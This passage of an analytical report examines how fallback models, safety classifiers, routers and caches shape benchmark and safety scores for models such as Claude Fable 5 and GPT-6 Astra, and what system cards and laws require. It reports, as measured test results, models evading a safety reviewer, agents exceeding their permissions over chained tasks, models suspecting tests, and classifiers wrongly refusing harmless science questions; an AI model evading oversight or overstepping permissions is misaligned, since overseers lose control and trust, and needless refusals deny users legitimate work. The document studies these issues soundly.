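- The fallback model can't read Fable 5.1's stored reasoning. It may therefore take over a job without knowing why Fable made its earlier choices, much like Claude Code with its caching bug in spring 2026.
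- After a fallback, the API remembers the choice for about an hour and sends later turns of that conversation straight to the fallback model. These turns don't carry the usual marker of a handover, so a tester who counts markers will count too few. Replaying the same conversation within the hour may also skip Fable, so repeated runs may not be independent.
- If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal instead of an answer. A busy service can therefore refuse more often than a quiet one, with the same models and the same classifiers.

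With the default, Anthropic can also change its recommended fallback without developers changing their programs. Developers who want a fixed system can name up to three fallback models themselves. Anthropic can still update the classifiers that decide when those models are used, as it did for biology on 6 August 2026, so a test report needs the test date as well as the names of the models.

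## Independent benchmarks of Claude Fable 5 with fallback

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, outside testers had to decide how to score the questions that Anthropic's classifiers blocked. Depending on the setup, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those questions or they went unanswered. Different scoring rules put Fable 5 second or 94th on the same science test.

### Three ways to score a blocked question

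Suppose the classifiers block a share b of the questions in a test. Fable 5 gets a share a_F of the remaining questions right, and the fallback gets a share a_O of the blocked ones right. The test can then produce three scores:

blocks count as failures: (1 − b) × a_F

the fallback's answers count: (1 − b) × a_F + b × a_O

only Fable 5's own answers count: a_F

Counting blocked questions as failures measures what a developer gets from the API with the fallback off. Counting the fallback's answers measures what people get in Claude's apps, where Opus 4.8 automatically answers blocked questions. Scoring only Fable 5's own answers comes closest to measuring the model itself, but it leaves out the questions that the classifiers block.

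The three rules give very different results on ProgramBench, a programming test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch that surveys the testers' results, reports a fallback rate of 100% on this test. Fable 5 would therefore score zero under the first rule and the same as Opus 4.8 under the second, while the third would have no scores to average. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, does well on the test. Mowshowitz lists its scores as 84% to 93%, compared with 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8.

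### Artificial Analysis and Vals AI

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before release and included the fallback model's answers in the score. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9. It fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On GDPval-AA, a test of office-type work, it did so on only 2% of tasks.

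The fallback seems to have mattered a little on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable 5 scored 53%, over 7 points more than Opus 4.8 alone, and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions. If Opus 4.8 did as well on those questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. If they had counted as failures, Fable 5 would have scored roughly 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8 alone but by less than half the margin.

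Vals AI, another testing company, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many requests, especially those about biology and cybersecurity. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the company also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the Vals Index combines tests of economically useful work.

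| Test | With fallback | Refusals as failures | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |

The 37.6-point gap on GPQA Diamond comes entirely from the scoring rule. It equals b × a_O, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. The two models together got 6.8% of the questions wrong, and Fable 5 may have refused some of those too, so it must have refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between 89% and 100%. Someone who saw only its 55.56% score and 94th-place rank might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at science.

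The overall index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks involve biology or hacking. A law firm could safely ignore the difference between the rules, but a biology laboratory that looked only at the index would underestimate how much that difference affects its work.

### Counting only the answered questions

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reported two scores for Fable 5, one that counts refusals as failures and one that covers only the questions it answered. The study used the API without a fallback. The last column below estimates what falling back to Opus 4.8 would have added, assuming Opus 4.8 does as well on the refused questions as on the whole test.

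| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Refusals as failures | Answered questions only | Opus 4.8 alone | Estimate with fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% | 64.2% |

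Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 equals or beats the other models on every test once they leave out the refusals. That isn't quite fair, because it compares Fable 5's score on some of the questions with the other models' scores on all of them. The classifiers refuse some kinds of questions more often than others. On MedQA, the basic-science part of the exam made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. It would be fairer to score every model on the questions that Fable 5 answered.

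The problem is extreme on RareBench, where models suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. The API refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and only six replies were usable. The paper reports a first-guess accuracy of 0.36% for Fable 5 and says it was computed on the six replies, but no score out of six gives 0.36%, while four correct out of 1,122 does. Fable 5 therefore seems to have got four of the six right, or 67%. Neither percentage is a good measure of its skill at diagnosis. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts, 104 got answers, with a first-guess accuracy of 39.4%. The researchers warn that these 104 aren't a representative sample either.

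All 1,945 refusals in the study carried Fable 5's name in the API's model field. The API should return that name when a developer hasn't opted in to the fallback, though Okonkwo and colleagues treat it as a conflict with Anthropic's description of the fallback. They are right to be careful with the field, which they call a "best-effort signal" instead of a confirmed record of routing.

### Agents' Last Exam and switches during a task

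Results are harder to attribute to one model when two models work on the same task. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long jobs that professionals had already done in their work, such as financial filings and 3D models. An agent passes a task only with full marks. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0%, and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 15.8%. The main results have no separate row for the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.

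*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives that breakdown. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, but these figures don't fit together:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

A combined score of 22.0% would require about 15% of tasks to be diverted. The 35% may include tasks that were flagged but not counted as diverted, or it may come from a different set of runs. Until someone publishes task-by-task results, the combined score is safer to use than the 35%.

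Even the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% is weak evidence that handovers hurt performance. The public test set has 152 tasks, so 15% of them is 23 tasks and 35% is 53. In groups of that size, a difference of 5.2 points is one to three tasks. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been unusually hard, at least for GPT-5.5, which passed 24.0% of all tasks and apparently 23.8% of those that Fable 5 did alone.

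Claude Code recorded each model switch as a separate event in the log but did not mention it in the answer, so a tester who saved only the finished work would have attributed all of it to Fable 5. Even with the log, the tester has to decide how to attribute the result when Fable 5 plans a job and Opus 4.8 completes it.

Late interruptions are common in some kinds of work. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes tests of a later model on biology tasks. On several of these benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. The median refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback so that this work isn't lost.

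### Why ARC Prize declined

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a different reason. It keeps some of its puzzles private because they lose their value once a developer can train on them. Testing a commercial model requires sending these puzzles to the company's servers, so ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to retain them. Anthropic doesn't meet this requirement because it retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days as one of its safeguards. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

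A safeguard against misuse thus hindered an independent check without changing any answers. Some other testers also held back private questions. The obstacle may have been temporary, because The Decoder's headline *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* implies that Fable 5 later received a score on ARC-AGI-3.

### How testers handle later Claude models

Vals AI's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), gives both kinds of score for the model, which was released on 1 September 2026. It also gives the number of tasks in which a fallback, Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, was used, so readers can calculate the third score, for tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone.

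| Test | Tasks with a fallback | Fallback's work counts | Those tasks count as failures | Fable 5.1's own tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the highest of the three scores is almost four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (41.8%), and 32 of the other 195 were solved after a fallback. The 41.8% isn't an estimate of how Fable 5.1 would do on the whole test without classifiers, because the tasks that trigger the classifiers may be harder. All three scores can be calculated from three published counts, which any tester could provide.

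Artificial Analysis now includes the setup in the model's name, listing "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback)" in *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. In September, it reported that fallbacks had written about 4% of the output tokens. This figure can't be compared directly with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. The two shares can differ widely in the same set of tests because a blocked exam question may need only a short answer, while an agent's job can run to many thousands of tokens.

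Other leaderboards give less detail. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%, along with its effort setting, running time and token count. It doesn't list a fallback rate, although Anthropic's classifiers can decline requests to Opus 5.5 too.

*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well language models can simulate an environment in text, shows why that information matters. It used no fallback, and the stated reason for 99.4% of the refusals was a restriction on cyber content. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

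| Model | Refused | Score on answered questions | Score with refusals as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% | about 7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% | about 22% |
| Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% | about 16% |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% | about 26% |

When refusals count as failures, Fable 5.1 appears three times as good as Fable 5, but the two perform equally well on the questions each answered. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from fewer refusals, which helps customers but isn't evidence that the model is more capable.

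### Scores after the classifiers change

Anthropic can also change the classifiers without changing the model's name, as it did when it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026. Mercor, a company that builds tests from professional work, ran its benchmarks before and after that change. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the June results, and *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares them with the new ones.

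| Mercor's test | June | After the return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents (law, banking and consulting) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE, the software test, shrank from 20 points to 9.5. Almost all of the loss was in Observability, where the model must find faults using a running system's logs and measurements. Mercor blames the classifier Anthropic added at the time, which raised more false alarms during debugging. This is plausible because scores on the professional tasks, which rarely look like hacking, hardly changed.

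How far a score moves depends on the scoring rule. If a new classifier blocks an extra share Δ of the questions, the scores fall by

blocks count as failures: Δ × a_F

the fallback's answers count: Δ × (a_F − a_O)

where a_F and a_O now refer to the newly blocked questions. If Fable 5 would solve 70% of these and Opus 4.8 60%, blocking another tenth of the test costs 7 points under the first rule and 1 under the second. Mercor describes blocked prompts as going to Opus 4.8. If its own tests ran that way, a fall of 19 points is remarkable. Either the classifier flagged a large share of tasks on which Fable 5 had been far better, or Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over halfway than when it starts from scratch.

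*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because a score without the classifiers describes a model that the public can't use, and a score with them describes "a moving target". The moving target is a good reason to repeat the test after each change, but "impossible" is too strong. Mercor's two runs measured how much the service had changed, which is useful to know.

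Changes in a model's score are harder to explain when the test changes too. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June, when its index had ten tests. By the launch of Opus 5, the index had nine, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 60 for Fable 5 with fallback and 61 for Opus 5. Fable 5's score on the Vals AI index has fallen from about 75% to 66.54%. Readers can't tell from these numbers whether the classifiers contributed to the decline. The one-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is also small enough that a different scoring rule might reverse it, particularly since biology questions trigger Fable 5's fallback but not Opus 5's.

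### Using these scores in safety tests

All of these tests measure how well a model does useful work, but they also provide evidence about one safety-related quantity, the rate of false alarms. Exam questions in science and medicine are harmless, so the refusal rates of 17.4% on MedQA and at least 37.6% on GPQA Diamond show how often the classifiers blocked such questions by mistake. These rates don't show how many dangerous requests got through, because the tests contained few or none. A classifier that blocks many harmless questions can still miss a cleverly worded dangerous request.

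When refusals count as failures, a low score also doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. Fable 5's 55.56% on GPQA Diamond reflects the answers that the classifiers withheld, and anyone who got past them could use a model that answers at least 89% of such questions correctly.

Safety testers have to choose between the same three rules. Treating every block as final gives the lowest score in a capability test but the best score in a safety test, because a blocked request counts as safe whatever the fallback then writes. For the hypothetical service introduced at the start, whose fallback receives 600 of 1,000 risky requests, this rule would count all 600 as safe.

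| Rule | Harmful replies | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks count as safe | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
| The fallback's answers count | 28 of 1,000 | 2.8% |
| Only the main model's own answers count | 4 of 400 | 1.0% |

A tester who used an API with the fallback off would report a rate of 0.4%, but people using an app that switches models automatically would face a rate seven times as high.

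## What system cards, standards and laws say about the serving stack

To choose between those scoring rules, a tester needs to know which parts of the stack were running during the developer's tests. Recent system cards, the obvious source, are fairly informative about which safeguards were on but much less so about routers, caches and numerical precision.

### Safeguards on or off

OpenAI states in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra what surrounded the model in most of the safety tests.

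| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What surrounded the model |
| --- | --- |
| Difficult requests based on real conversations | No system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | No production safeguards, such as classifiers |
| Honesty about coding work | No standard developer prompt, although OpenAI's own products all include one |
| Office tasks on a computer | Tested with and without the default rules on asking for confirmation |
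| Conversations with under-18s | Protections for under-18s on |
| Hidden instructions (run with the company Gray Swan) | Safeguards on |
| Searches for cyber and biology jailbreaks | Safeguards on |

OpenAI turns safeguards off in the basic tests to make sure that the model behaves well by itself. That is a sound reason, but the results can mislead readers about how much safer one product is than another. A good example is the set of office tasks that OpenAI designed to tempt models into mistakes such as unauthorised payments, which it ran with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

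| Model | Unintended outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra is 15.4 points better than Sol without the policy, but only 5 points better with it, which is how people normally use these models. The policy's few paragraphs of instructions improved Sol's result a lot and Astra's hardly at all.

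Testing only with safeguards on can also mislead, because the safeguards can mask a model that would otherwise comply with harmful requests. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological misuse, describes such a case in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. In a test about evading biological screening, every variant with full production safeguards refused, but an early variant with the outer classifiers switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

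Some published tests don't match any deployment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports how the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex handled harmful requests in ordinary chat. OpenAI included these results for consistency with its other cards, but warned that they don't reflect the real risk because it would never offer this model in a general chat application. A separate chapter covers the safeguards that matter more for a coding agent, such as a sandbox with no network access by default. Users can loosen these safeguards.

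Anthropic is similarly open about safeguards. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 names the fallback model and gives reasons for testing with or without the classifiers. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic infers that Fable 5 will be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. That inference doesn't cover the fallback model's replies. In the system card for the next version, Anthropic compares Claude Opus 5 on cyber tests with Mythos 5.1 rather than the more heavily guarded Fable 5.1.

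### Snapshots, routers and caches

It is harder to tell which snapshot a score describes. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. The tests also change. In the main text, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer in 5% of attempts. In an appendix added less than three weeks later, the figure is 7.3%, on a slightly updated version of the test. A reader who compared numbers from the two parts of the card could mistake the effect of a changed test for a change in the model.

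Google gave more precise details with its 2025 benchmark scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the dated model identifier, the API it used and the sampling settings. The benchmarks measured ability rather than safety, but the same details would help in any safety test.

OpenAI's chapters on model safety, robustness and safeguards for Astra don't mention a router, a fallback model, a serving cache or numerical precision. OpenAI may have tested them, but a reader can't tell from those chapters. OpenAI lists measures it may take against a risky account, such as stricter blocking, restricted access to some capabilities, or a ban. The list doesn't name rerouting to another model, which OpenAI's help page included by late November, although "restricted access" could cover it.

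The card does disclose one important difference between endpoints. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions, and can pause the conversation. It doesn't use this monitor on the Chat Completions API, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses API, it monitors requests that lack a persistent conversation identifier, but can't connect them to each other or pause the conversation automatically. Two developers who use GPT-6 Astra may therefore have different protection, depending on how they wrote their software.

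Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. This mode may use different hardware or batching, so testers should record which mode they used.

### What makes a developer update its card

OpenAI changed the Astra card several times in September 2026. It clarified its alignment tests, corrected health scores from a misconfigured evaluation, and added an appendix on two smaller models. On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to those two models. The updated models kept their names, so someone looking up "GPT-6 Sol" has to check the date to find the right results.

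The most relevant addition came on 29 September, when OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and handle email, shopping and office work. Dots use an existing model, Astra, but OpenAI tested the combination because Astra was running in a new *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In these tests, the cyber safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both the old and new harnesses.

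OpenAI also tested whether dots stay within their permissions over a series of related tasks, which matters more for an agent that never stops. It gave dots a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and changed what they were allowed to do along the way. Dots went moderately beyond their permissions in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. Astra's original tests consisted mostly of separate tasks, so they couldn't have shown how quickly this rate rose.

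This is a good precedent for retesting when only the software around a model changes. But a new product is hard to overlook because it has a launch date and a team to prepare it. An engineer can adjust a router's threshold at any time, and nobody outside the company may hear about it. Anthropic revised its Fable 5 card within two days of the launch, but only after public criticism had made it replace a safeguard.

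### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance through the European Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The code's safety chapter applies to models rather than whole systems, but signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding architecture, other software, and the computing power available when the model runs. Their evaluations should also match the expected use, for example by giving the model the tools it will have in use.

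For each model, signatories to the Code send the Commission's AI Office a report covering the versions on offer and how their safeguards differ. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples of possible causes include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and changes in how the model is built into other systems. When a developer deliberately makes such a change to the model, it must complete the update before releasing the change. Developers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

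Under these terms, a router matters only through its effects. The developer doesn't need to update its report if the router merely sends simple questions to a smaller model, but it should if the router sends questions about pathogens to a model without the safeguards that the report relies on. The terms are weak here because a developer that never measures where risky requests go won't notice the problem.

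Companies that only host a model mostly fall outside these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Quantising a model uses far less, even when it removes a large share of the model's refusals.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a router or cache isn't one. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial, which leaves most of the decision to them.

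SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to rerun certain tests after every change to its router, that promise would be enforceable, which also gives the developer a reason to leave it out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them, and that detail would have had to cover much of the serving stack. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

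The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, has the clearest wording on deployment. It recommends measuring an AI system's performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", monitoring the system and its components in production, and having a plan for managing changes. Because it applies to whole systems, it covers routers and caches. But it's voluntary and doesn't specify which changes call for a new test.

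The table shows how the European and Californian texts would probably apply to four changes by a large developer. Neither text mentions these cases, so this is an interpretation.

| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prompt cache that works correctly | Nothing | Nothing |
| A router between models already assessed | An update if it materially undermines the safety case | Probably nothing |
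| Weights at lower precision | An update if it materially undermines the safety case | A new report if the developer considers the modification substantial |
| Removal of a classifier that the safety case relies on | An update | Depends on the developer's framework |

Leaks between customers are different because data protection law already covers them, as OpenAI discovered in Italy.

### Reporting on the whole system

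Abbas and colleagues propose a minimum set of facts to report about a deployed system, in eight parts: how useful the system is, whether it identifies the cases it should pass on, how severe its failures are, what it costs, how much human checking it needs, how stable it is across updates, what it retains, and how good its evidence is. They want developers to measure these on the complete system, using typical requests plus extra samples of hostile, unfamiliar and high-stakes ones.

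Their reason for adding high-stakes requests is that a router can predict people's preferences accurately on average and still send exactly the wrong cases to the cheap model. They also weigh savings against harm. The cost of a request, in their accounting, is

C = inference + retries + human review + Σ p_k L_k

where p_k is the chance of failure type k and L_k is the damage it does. Take an invented router that saves one cent per request but raises the chance of a $500 mistake from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected damage rises by two cents, so the router loses money even though the bill for computing falls. Abbas and colleagues don't put a price on severe harms such as a dangerous clinical error. Those get a fixed limit on their probability, and the limit should hold for each affected group as well as on average. They also think that the operator shouldn't set these limits alone,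 since it benefits from loose ones.

For updates, they suggest running the old and new versions of a system on the same requests and calculating

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request on or authorising an action. If, in a test of 1,000 requests, a new router makes the system answer 25 that it used to decline and decline 25 that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same but D is 5%. The developer also knows which 50 requests to read.

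Two additions would make D more useful for serving stacks. First, the developer should run the old system twice, because the outcome can change without any update. If those two runs differ on 3% of requests, most of that 5% may be noise. Second, the outcome should include which model served the request. Otherwise D stays at zero when a router swaps one model for another and both answer, however different the answers are. Abbas and colleagues recognise that D does not measure changes in content and recommend scoring correctness separately.

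Their list has no entry for the served model, cache hits or numerical precision, so a developer could complete all eight parts and still leave readers unable to identify the stack it had tested. The proposal is also conceptual, so nobody knows how much work it would take.

### Records of what a cascade did

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a proposal for cascades, based on the problem that a summary can look right when the routing was wrong. For example, a cascade might be designed to pay for a large model only when a checker rejects the small model's answer. In an experiment with stored answers, a programming mistake could let the router see the large model's answer before deciding whether to pay for it. The final answers, number of calls and total cost might still be the same as in a correct run.

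An auditor who sees only summaries of runs must give the same verdict to any two runs with the same summary, even if one is valid and the other isn't. This limit applies to audits of any operator that publishes only the share of requests handled by each model.

Hu and colleagues therefore log every step, including the calls the cascade made, what each returned, the remaining budget, and the calls that failed because a model was unavailable or too expensive. They freeze the log before anyone scores the answers. A program then checks it against eight rules, for instance that the costs add up and that each answer matches the stored copy.

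A second check detects when the router uses hidden information without the log recording it. The check replays a decision with the router's permitted inputs held constant, but changes something that should still be hidden, such as the large model's unopened answer. If the router's decision changes, it must have used the hidden information.

In tests with planted faults, the two checks together caught 99.8% of both logged and unlogged ones and raised no false alarms on clean records. Correcting the faulty records changed about 34% of the conclusions about quality and cost. This 34% is the best argument for keeping such logs, at least in research, although it describes faults that the researchers chose to plant.

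The method assumes that the recording software records events accurately, so it's better at finding mistakes than at catching an operator that wants to mislead. It also shows only whether a cascade followed its rules. A cascade could pass every check while sending dangerous requests to its least safe model, if its rules require that. The record of unavailable and skipped models may be the most useful part for safety, because it would show whether people get a different model when the service is busy.

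### Naming the model and replaying real work

The simplest proposal is to name the served model in each reply, as Microsoft's router and Anthropic's apps already do voluntarily. This would settle many of the disputes over Codex and ChatGPT. It wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's 2025 serving errors, because the named model was the one answering.

An operator could add a short configuration code that changes whenever the operator changes the router, system prompt, classifiers or numerical precision. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this is feasible for most of the stack. People write prompt templates and server settings as text, so software can compare two versions and verify that a copy is exact. Software can't tell from two sets of trained weights how the models' behaviour differs. Customers could see from the code that something had changed, but testing would still be needed to find out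 whether the change mattered.

OpenAI has a method that could serve as that test. Before releasing GPT-6 Sol, it took 50,319 coding tasks from its own employees' work, simulated how the new model would have handled them, and had the results checked for misaligned behaviour. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious problems, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 1,000 tasks, OpenAI would have expected about one flag for each model, too few to learn much from.

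OpenAI used this design to compare models, but an operator could also keep the models fixed and change the router. Replayed work isn't quite the same as live work, though. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that the model suspected a test in 8.83% of the simulated tasks, against 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from customers'.

### Cost, secrecy and constant change

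The model's replies add little to the cost of retesting. At the standard price of Fable 5.2, 1,000 requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output cost $24, and fast mode doubles that. For about $1,150, a developer could test four models at these prices on two endpoints, with fast mode on and off and fallback on and off, sending 1,000 requests in every combination. Long reasoning would raise these figures, and so would paying people to check the grades. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming for Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours.

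The number of configurations is a more serious problem. Those 32 combinations leave out cache contents, batch sizes, hardware types and software versions. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects depended on 11,508 packages. Nobody can test every combination, but the evidence so far gives a rough order of priority. Changing the model or classifiers, or using very low precision, can alter refusals a great deal, while batching seldom does. A developer could test the first group directly and check the rest by sending the same fixed requests to each part of the live service.

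Developers can also object that details of a router or classifier are trade secrets, or would help people evade it. The second concern is stronger, since attackers would know what to aim for if the threshold were published, but it doesn't justify withholding results. A developer can publish how many of 1,000 risky test requests reached each model, and how many got a harmful reply, without explaining how the router chose. Developers can give the details to people who need them. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming companies feedback on which stage of its safeguards had blocked them, and keeps a fuller safeguards report unpublished. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

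A stack may also change faster than anyone can report on it. OpenAI replaced the configurations during SecureBio's assessment, which took less than three weeks. If every small adjustment required a new system card, developers would either stop making improvements or publish cards that nobody read. It would be more practical to run a small fixed test after each change, and a larger one when its results change by more than they do between two runs of the unchanged system. The Code of Practice already allows this, because signatories choose trigger points for lighter evaluations.

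Small tests can't rule out rare harms. If a system produces no harmful replies in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of harmful replies is about 3/n. To show that a severe failure happens less than once in 10,000 risky requests, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them after any change that might affect the result. The replies would cost around $720 at the price above, but someone would also have to write 30,000 realistic requests and grade the answers reliably. For failures that rare, developers will have to rely mostly on monitoring the live service, and they need to record which model and configuration was running during each incident to trace its cause.
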